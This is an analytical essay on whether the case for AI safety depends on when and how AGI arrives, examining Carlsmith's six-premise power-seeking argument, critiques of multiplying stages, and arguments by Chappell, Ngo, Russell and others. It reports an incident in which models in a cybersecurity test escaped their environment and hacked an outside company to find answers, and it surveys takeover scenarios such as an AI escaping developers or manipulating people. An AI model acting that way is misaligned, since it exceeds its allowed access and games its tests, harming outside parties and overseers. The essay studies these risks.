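# Does the Case for AI Safety Depend on When and How AGI Arrives?

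## What is the case for AI safety, and when does it depend on a premise?

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially the harm that would follow if people lost control of it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the first decades of computing. It now has its own research field, and teams inside AI companies and parts of several governments work on it. People who share the worry disagree about timing. Some expect machines to outperform humans within a few years, while others think this may be decades away but want to prepare anyway.

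Despite these differences, the arguments share three claims. Developers may build AI that is more capable than people. Nobody can yet ensure that such an AI would do what people want. And a failure could be irreversible, because an AI more capable than the people trying to stop it might keep them from ever regaining control.

The claim that developers may build such AI is plausible, because many of them are trying to. *Loss of control*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that AI companies want systems that can outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. The claim about ignorance also has strong support. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls it indisputable that nobody knows how to make AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. This is partly because engineers design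 how a modern system learns, but its behaviour emerges from the training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, likewise describes alignment, the task of getting AI to act in line with human intentions, as an open scientific problem.

Recent incidents support the claim that developers cannot guarantee good behaviour, but they fall well short of showing that future AI will try to take over. In one that 80,000 Hours describes, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and hacked into an outside company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Nobody had asked them to escape. Yet 80,000 Hours also concedes that there is no substantial evidence so far of AI systems seeking power unprompted or systematically trying to undermine human control.

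The possibility of an irreversible failure is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others dismiss such scenarios because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He thinks humans have the advantage of making the first move.

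### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, a single AGI system could do the desk work of a tax lawyer, a schoolteacher and a structural engineer as well as people in those jobs do. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with ten equally weighted groups of abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Bengio's standard is higher, at the level of a human expert in basically any cognitive task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human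 cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

Two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it counts as AGI, which matters for arguments about when AGI will arrive. It matters less for the danger, which depends on what the system can do and what it aims at.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform physicists, generals and programmers the way chess programs already outperform chess champions. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system that could only do scientific research, but did it better and more cheaply than any laboratory, might be transformative even if it failed at many tasks a ten-year-old can do.

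A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Someone might put 20% on AGI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, with the remaining 10% for later or never. Saying that this person "expects AGI in 2045" would leave out most of their view, including the 20% chance of AGI by 2030. A pathway is the technical route to AGI. Two people with identical timelines may expect different pathways, one through larger versions of today's language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the other through new algorithms that resemble those of the brain.

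Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, as Bengio describes it, the owner of an AI that matches the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once to speed up AI research. The step to superintelligence might then take months, whereas in a slow takeoff it could take decades.

Finally, an AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned to reach a place rather than to collect a coin, and the difference had not shown up in training.

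### Three conclusions that need different support

People draw at least three conclusions from the common core, often without distinguishing them: that the risk is serious, that people should work on it now, and that this work should take priority over work on other problems such as pandemics or global poverty.

A risk can be serious without being likely, because seriousness depends on both the chance of an outcome and how bad it would be. 80,000 Hours holds that even a 1% chance of something like human extinction deserves to be taken very seriously. By that standard, people can disagree a good deal about the probability and still agree that the risk is serious. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' figure is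 below 1%, but few people would accept a one in 260 chance that everyone they know will die.

The conclusion that work should be done now also requires that early work is useful and that waiting does harm. Bengio argues for this on the grounds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows when AGI will come. Someone could accept that the risk is serious and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think future AI will differ too much from today's for present research to carry over.

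The case for prioritizing AI safety over other problems requires further premises. In January, the philosopher Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) offered a deliberately minimal argument that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precaution. The commenter fergusq doubted that superintelligence had even a 1% chance of arriving within a decade, but argued that even at 1%, AI safety would be a poor choice for people trying to do the most good. According to fergusq, the field is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already fund it, and it is not tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

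Even if fergusq is right on both counts, the risk could still be as serious as Chappell thinks. Only the claim that it should come first would be weakened. To establish that claim, one has to show how little effort the problem receives, how much difference extra effort would make, and how both compare with the alternatives. 80,000 Hours includes these considerations in its own case. Four of its five claims concern the danger, and the fifth is that work on the problem is neglected and tractable. Its evidence of neglect is fairly good. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, up from about 300 in 2022, while a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. Its evidence of tractability is weaker. Most AI researchers in a 2023 survey rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI, and we can't tell from a headcount what one more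 researcher would achieve.

The difference between the conclusions can affect where people donate. Another participant in the discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* thought it was probably right for society to spend some resources on the risk of AGI within ten years, but did not know whether AI safety was the best use of charitable money, and gave to animal welfare.

### What "AGI will arrive by 2030" does to each conclusion

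A premise can bear on a conclusion in different ways. The claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 is a useful test case because it can do so in all of these ways.

Take the conclusion that methods for controlling AGI must be ready by 2030. Here the premise is necessary. If AGI comes in 2050, the methods must be ready by 2050, and the earlier deadline has lost its basis. (A mere chance of AGI by 2030 might justify aiming for that year as a precaution, but that is a different and weaker conclusion.)

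Now take the conclusion that AGI poses a serious risk. An early date makes it more probable and more urgent without being necessary to it. Imagine that the person with the timeline above puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives by 2030, and at 4% if it arrives between 2030 and 2100, since a later date leaves more time for safety research. The overall chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives this century is then

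0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

If this person became certain that AGI would arrive by 2030, the figure would rise to 10%. If they ruled out arrival by 2030 and scaled up the probabilities of later dates proportionally, it would fall to 3.5%. The numbers are invented, but a premise can nearly triple an estimate of risk in this way, and the risk can still be serious without it.

Lastly, someone who has already decided to work on AI safety may choose a different project depending on when they expect AGI. If AGI will arrive by 2030, a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate will come too late, and it makes more sense to work on the models that companies already have. If AGI is more likely in 2050, the treaty becomes a reasonable bet. The premise about timing affects which project is best, but the reason for working on AI safety doesn't depend on it.

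Whether the case for AI safety depends on AGI arriving by 2030 therefore varies with the conclusion being argued for. A critic who shows that 2030 is far too early has removed a deadline, lowered an estimate and perhaps changed a few research plans, but has not settled whether the risk is serious.

### What an argument gains and loses when a premise goes

There is a simple reason for wanting to do without a premise. For any two claims A and B,

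P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and because the last factor cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) is never above P(A). Let A be the claim that AGI arrives by 2100, at 90%, and B the claim that it will be a scaled-up language model, at 50% if A is true. An argument that needs both has premises that are jointly true with a probability of 45%. An argument that needs only A has twice that. Long chains suffer most. Five premises, each 80% probable given the ones before, are all true with a probability of about 33%, and with two of them gone the figure is 51%. This is why it matters how many steps a detailed version of the case has, such as the one in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

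Weakening a premise has a similar effect. If AGI arrives by 2030, it also arrives by 2100, so the later date must be at least as probable. Leonard Dung uses the later date in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, where the first of four premises is that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. That premise would be much harder to defend with 2030 in place of 2100.

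Weakening a premise usually weakens the conclusion too. In the invented example, the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and leads to catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.10, or 2%. Moving the date to 2100 raises this to 4.8%, but the conclusion no longer supports a deadline of 2030. The later date also lowers the chance of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, from 10% to about 5%. An advocate who gives up the early date has to explain why several more decades of research would not solve the problem.

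The case for AI safety can be made without a date. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the case in conditional form before criticising it, beginning with what is likely to be true if superhuman AI systems are built. No forecast of AGI can refute such a claim, but the claim alone gives nobody a reason to act, this year or ever, without the further premise that such systems have a real chance of being built.

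Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives the probability that this particular argument is sound. Critics of long arguments sometimes overlook that the conclusion may be true for other reasons. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard argument for AGI ruin with explicit premises and a conclusion, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people who expect ruin do so because of many separate lines of evidence, not a crisp deduction. That reply is fair, but it makes the belief harder to examine, since a critic who defeats one line of evidence can always be pointed to the next. If a valid argument has premises that are jointly 2% probable, its conclusion is at least 2% probable. How much higher that probability should be depends on what other ways the conclusion could be true and how likely each of them is.

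## What does the detailed version of the argument assume?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the case for concern step by step and gave each step a probability. He asked how likely it is that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces how valuable humanity's future could be.

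The argument concerns AI systems that have three properties but need not be AGI. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but lacks this understanding because it models only the board.

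Carlsmith's six premises are below. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | Date |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Partly pathway |
| 3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Partly pathway |
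| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Neither |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered. | 40% | Neither |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Neither |

None of the premises specifies a technical route to AI, but the route affects two of the probabilities. Carlsmith gives premise 2 only 80% because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the valuable work even if none of them makes plans or understands power. On premise 3, he expects more trouble if developers still use something like today's machine learning, which selects systems for their measured behaviour but gives no one direct control over their objectives. A different route could lower both numbers, but both premises would still be relevant.

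Premises 4 and 5 are mostly about how people respond. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far less severe than humanity permanently losing power. Premise 6 is a value judgement, since someone might think that the AI systems would use the future well.

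Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true. He says that the main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive, and he doesn't treat a sudden takeoff as essential. He also leaves open what people can do about the risk and how that work compares with work on other problems. So even if all six premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the risk is serious.

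### How far the date moves the total

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The last five premises multiply to 0.079, which is the chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070. The total risk is 0.079 times the probability of premise 1, that they will be feasible by then. Someone who thinks Carlsmith is far too optimistic about AI progress might put premise 1 at 0.30, for a total of 2.4%, while someone who has watched AI since 2021 might put it at 0.95, for a total of 7.5%. A sceptic who disputes only the date would have to put premise 1 below about 13% to bring the total under 1%, a level that 80,000 Hours still considers very serious.

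This calculation probably understates the effect of the date, because it holds the other five numbers fixed. An early arrival would leave less time for research on premise 3, and an arrival in 2068 would leave only two years for premises 4 and 5 to come true. Even so, an early date has a limited effect on its own. Certainty about premise 1 would raise the total to 7.9%, whereas certainty about premises 3 and 5 would raise it to 32%.

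In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. An earlier expected date could hardly explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the date would, by itself, leave the estimate below 10%. Part of the increase may come from premise 5. He had been thinking of raising its probability because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may well go on to lose control completely.

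Superforecasters' estimates also suggest that the date is not the main point of dispute. In 2023, a group of them worked through the same six premises and gave the one about the date a probability of 80%, well above Carlsmith's 65%, but put the overall risk at only 1%. They were much more doubtful about the later premises, and gave premise 5 a probability of 5%.

None of these figures is stable. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high probabilities for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports him saying that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". Carlsmith's premises are guesses too, but critics can see which ones to dispute.

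### Does multiplying many stages understate the risk?

Some people who are more worried than Carlsmith object to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to list the stages an outcome must pass through, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them until the outcome looks very unlikely.

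Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast might have been reasonable, but he faults Silver for treating the later stages as though Trump's success in the earlier ones would reveal nothing about his strength as a candidate.

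The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies turn out to be incompetent at handling AI. If they are, premises 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if they are not, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance of both is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, or 41%.

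Once premise 4 has come true, incompetence is the likely explanation, so the probability of premise 5 should rise to 82%. Carlsmith correctly uses conditional probabilities, but according to Yudkowsky, people who only imagine a surprising event rarely change their minds as much as they would if it happened.

Nate Soares (2021), also of MIRI, adds in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people who want to sound reasonable will give every premise a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* premises then comes out at about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject, which is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith had given both a three-premise and a six-premise version, and his 5% falls between those figures. Soares's own estimates for the same question were 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

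So splitting the argument lowered Soares's total by eight percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap between him and Carlsmith. The date doesn't explain it either. In the three-premise version, Soares puts 85% on the date premise, 95% on alignment being hard and 95% on the resulting systems causing catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures are 65%, 35% and 20%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for the date, his total would rise from 4.6% to 6%. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's, his would fall from 77% to 59%. However, Soares says he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070, so some of his confidence in the other two premises rests on expecting it earlier.

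Carlsmith replies that leaving steps out can also mislead. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be split up, because it requires several unlikely events and a single claim would hide them. Similarly, adding an overlooked but necessary step with a probability of 70% would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 3.6%. Carlsmith thinks at least three steps are unavoidable here: AI of the relevant kind arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

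The method also has some practical support. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and asked for more evidence about how the approach performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

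If the premises together guarantee the conclusion, a person with consistent beliefs will get the same probability from three of them as from six. If the answers differ, the person has made a mistake, but the difference alone doesn't show which answer is better. The superforecasters' median answers for the six premises, for example, multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. The gap is a reason to suspect that long versions of the argument give figures that are too low, but hardly a reason to multiply Carlsmith's 5% by fifteen.

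### Several routes to the same outcome

Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen in other ways. For instance, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Other writers think such alternatives deserve much more weight. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls an argument like Carlsmith's conjunctive, because disaster requires several conditions to hold at once. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition.

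In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala discusses the familiar story in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over the world. The story is very specific, as critics say, but Sotala points out that each part of it has substitutes. The AI need not be superintelligent if it is good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It need not escape if a company releases it to make money, or if managers follow its advice because the advice has never been wrong. Control could also pass gradually to many AIs. In another of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak AIs each act against humans early, despite poor odds, because they expect a stronger rival to appear.

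Not all of these routes lead to the outcome Carlsmith had in mind. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it kills ten million people or more, and an event that killed ten million would leave most of humanity alive and possibly still in charge. So one can't simply add the probabilities of Sotala's scenarios to Carlsmith's 5%.

A single premise can also be true for any of several reasons. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AGI with strong scientific and engineering ability could quickly outperform humans, and that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Showing that AI will gain little from speed therefore doesn't refute the premise.

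How much extra routes add depends on what they have in common. Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3%,

nearly three times the chance of any one of them. Now suppose that all three require the same premise, for example that somebody builds APS systems, and that they are independent once it is true. Each route still has an overall probability of 5%.

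| Probability of the shared premise | Probability of each route if it is true | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

When all three routes share a premise, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that premise. Sharing a premise therefore lowers the total a lot if the premise is improbable, but hardly at all if it is probably true. If a critic refutes the shared premise, all three routes fail, whereas refuting one of three independent routes would still leave a total of 9.8%.

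Most of Sotala's routes require AI with dangerous abilities and aims that conflict with ours. Listing more routes is a good answer to someone who doubts that AI could escape or win a war against humanity, but it does little to persuade someone who thinks that capable AI is centuries away or that aligning it will be easy.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, reverses the method by listing what has to go right. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to prevent disaster, researchers have to solve alignment, and the organisation that first builds AGI has to act well. Each of these breaks down into further requirements, and Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. His earlier comments on Carlsmith include a simpler illustration. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and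 a competent research culture (60%), the chance of survival is 22.5%.

This version faces the same objection that Soares raised against Carlsmith. If humanity is competent enough to meet one requirement, it is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. Soares admits this and says his pessimism depends on humanity staying about as incompetent as he thinks it is now. Carlsmith doubts that all the requirements are necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. A commenter, titotal, noticed that Soares also assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity.

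Time also matters more here than in Carlsmith's argument. Several of Soares's requirements, such as finding every lethal problem early enough to solve it, are hard to meet mainly because he expects little time. If AGI were a century away, Carlsmith's premises 2 to 6 could all still be true, but Soares's list would be much less frightening.

### Gaps that a later date would not fill

Grace breaks the case into different steps. In the version Grace criticises, superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed systems are economically valuable and partly because training may produce them unintentionally. Their goals would probably be bad by human standards, so the future would probably be bad too.

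Grace finds gaps throughout the argument. The goal-directed systems that businesses want may be much less single-minded than the ones that would take over the world. An AI's values might differ from ours only slightly, which need not be disastrous. Humans also owe much of their power to shared knowledge and tools, so an AI that is cleverer than any individual might not be able to overpower all humans together. Finally, the same argument may apply to corporations, which pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share all our values. Yet corporations have not taken control of the future from us.

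The comparison with corporations is the least convincing of these. As Carlsmith notes, a corporation consists of people, so human abilities limit it and human values guide it. Neither need be true of an organisation of AIs. The point about slight differences in values seems to me a stronger challenge to the case, because nobody yet knows how closely training will match an AI's values to ours.

None of these objections depends on when AGI arrives. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that agents with many different goals would seek power, and those challenges don't depend on timing either.

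Dung's argument, by contrast, does depend on a date. Its first premise is that AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible by 2100, based on how fast AI has been improving and how capable it already is. The second premise is that if people can build such AI, they will, because of incentives and failures of coordination. The third is that some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many actors may build powerful AI. The fourth is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help with many different goals.

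If AI progress stalled for several decades, Dung would lose the main evidence for the premise about 2100 and could no longer conclude that humanity will lose power this century. The stall would not affect the other three premises, because they describe what happens once such AI is possible, whenever that is.

A critic who debated the paper with Dung hardly mentioned the date. The critic argued that taking over the world gets harder as technology advances, much as owning a gun gives you little power once everyone else has one. So an AI surrounded by other capable AIs might do better by trading with humans than by fighting them, since war is risky and uses up resources. Dung replied that a single, unified agent with enough power and no concern for human welfare would still plausibly try to take control. He conceded, however, that the outcome is hard to predict if the AIs are not unified or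 are only partly misaligned.

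## How few premises can the case be stated with?

Most of the premises in Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments say that something is likely to happen. An argument can get by with less if it claims only that nobody can safely rule the bad outcome out. Chappell takes this approach in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, which he wrote in response to philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk. His steps, in his own order, are:

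1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops superintelligence. Nothing in principle prevents it, and we shouldn't expect society or politics to stop it by default. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and it is reasonable to allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
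3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible danger that humanity gradually loses power.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. They warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to qualify.

Applying that rule to AI gives Chappell his conclusion.

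This argument keeps a premise about timing, but a very weak one. Chappell claims only that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away. Someone who thinks there is a 97% chance that it will take longer, or never happen, can agree with him. His opening claim that superintelligence is a matter of time is stronger than he needs, since someone who doubts that it will ever exist might still allow a 1% chance of it in the next ten years. He assumes nothing about the pathway, and he doesn't need to assume a sudden takeoff because he includes a gradual loss of power.

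Most of the weight falls on the rule that a 1% chance is enough. It is easy to misread this as a 1% chance of extinction. Chappell means a 1% chance of developing a technology that humanity might not survive, and the risk of catastrophe is smaller than that. Carlsmith's last five premises put the chance of catastrophe at 7.9% if the dangerous systems become feasible. With that figure, the risk is

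0.01 × 0.079 = 0.00079, or about 1 in 1,270.

Someone who is 99% sure that humanity would survive superintelligence gets a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Chappell doesn't say how sure a person must be to count as confident, so he may be asking people to act on a risk ten or a hundred times smaller than the 1% chance of extinction that 80,000 Hours had in mind.

### Aliens and a second species

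Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, makes his case with a story in his book *Human Compatible*. As Henshall recounts it in *Stuart Russell*, a profile for *TIME*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

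The story assumes neither an early date nor a particular pathway, since it doesn't matter how the aliens travel. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell estimates that superintelligence will take longer still, about eighty years. The reply is absurd because something more capable than us is on its way and we will need time to prepare.

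But the story assumes that the aliens exist, whereas many sceptics doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former technical safety researcher, allows for this doubt in his version of the story in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). In it, a message says that aliens will land some time in the next century, but the message may be false and the aliens may be friendly. He thinks people should still put a lot of effort into making the landing go well, because it would be a huge event if it happened.

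Russell similarly argues that if a large asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. Hanson thinks this comparison overstates what we know. In his view, people have been told only that some "thing" will "interact" with them at some point, and they will know far more about it a decade beforehand, so he would save resources and wait. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much early work can achieve, but he is right that the warning about AI is vaguer than the sighting of an asteroid. Unlike an asteroid, though, AI is designed by people, who choose what kinds to build.

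Russell (2019) also puts the burden of proof on sceptics. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he complains that they have not explained why superintelligent AI will "necessarily" remain under human control. That is a high bar, because few technologies are necessarily safe. Chappell's demand is more reasonable, because he asks sceptics for grounds for confidence rather than a guarantee.

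Ngo's main argument compares AI with a second species. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology, and AI may become better than humans at both. Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and Bostrom also compares our position to that of gorillas.

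None of these premises includes a date, but the case still depends partly on how AGI arrives. Ngo intends the argument to cover AI with very different designs and training methods from today's, but he says many of his supporting arguments would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning. The premises could still be true in that case, but they would need new supporting arguments. The case also depends heavily on what the AIs aim at. Ngo is least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals and most confident that people will build them.

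In a version quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Carlsmith later reduced the argument to the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He concludes "That's scary" and admits that the logic is very far from airtight. One objection on the AI Impacts page is that a calculator is better than every human at sums yet dominates nobody. Russell lists the calculator among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. The objection fails against Ngo, because he is talking about the abilities that people use to keep control of the world. But if asked why a more powerful species would harm us, Carlsmith would reply with Ngo's claims about goals, so his version has fewer premises than Ngo's but relies on at least as many assumptions.

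### Six arguments that people can hold separately

People who agree that AI safety matters often have different reasons for thinking so. Ngo noticed this at a 2019 conference on beneficial AGI and afterwards separated six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He says a person can believe any one of them without the others, although they overlap and his division is subjective.

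| Argument | What could go wrong | What it assumes about how AI develops |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous maximisers | A superintelligence pursues a goal that leaves out much of what people value, and seizes control to achieve it. | AI improves very quickly once it passes human level. |
| Target loading | People know exactly what they want but can't build an agent that tries to do it. | Nothing about speed or pathway |
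| Prosaic alignment | AIs come to dominate the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and their decisions become too complex for people to correct. | AGI requires no breakthrough in understanding intelligence. |
| Human safety | An AI faithfully carries out the values of a person or group, and those values become incoherent or corrupt over a very long time. | Nothing about speed or pathway |
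| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use obedient AI to make weapons or a lasting dictatorship, or software bugs cause a disaster in some huge project. | AI is extremely good at tasks such as research or persuasion. |
| Large impacts | AGI changes the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change. | Nothing about speed or pathway |

None of the six arguments specifies a date for AGI. Refuting fast takeoff defeats only the argument about maximisers, and showing that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough defeats only the prosaic argument. But all six assume that somebody builds extremely capable AI, so a critic who denies that can reject them all.

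The argument from large impacts is the closest to Chappell's. Its strong form is the second species argument, while its weak form is only the claim that AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution. Ngo credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with pointing out that the weak form also requires that people can influence the long-term effects. Someone in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution might not have been able to do much to change where it led.

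Ngo finds it slightly suspicious that there are so many arguments for AI safety. If a field's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to keep believing it. But he points out that someone in the 1930s could have given at least four reasons to worry about nuclear weapons: deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction and political instability. Campaigners could have disagreed about those reasons and still been right to worry.

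### Objections to Chappell's argument

Chappell's argument drew several objections on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The commenter fergusq first objected that the 1% figure is too high. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for a particular decade should be far below 1% unless there is evidence that it is special. fergusq sees little such evidence, arguing that today's language models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 design those models are built on.

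Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI has just made progress that surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could soon reach that level.

fergusq answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. Computing seemed to be advancing fast then too, yet a century passed before engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell is happy to say that Lovelace should have been about 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle, because that leaves 1%, and 1% is all he claims. He also asked whether the present would make a list of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thinks it obviously would. If superintelligence is equally likely to come out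 of any period on a list of 100, the chance for the present one is 1%.

That calculation assumes that a hundred such periods would be enough, which fergusq has no reason to accept. Even so, Chappell has the stronger argument. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that current methods are relevant to superintelligence and, if they are, a 20% chance that they will produce it within ten years. The overall chance is already 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. To stay far below that, fergusq has to be almost certain about a question on which well-informed people disagree.

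Another commenter estimated the chance of AGI in the next decade without taking a view on current methods. The commenter assumed a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, then divided the figure for the next decade by five to be cautious, which left 0.5%. The commenter thought even 0.5% was worth worrying about, but conceded that forecasting technology a century ahead is extraordinarily hard and that 25% might be far too high.

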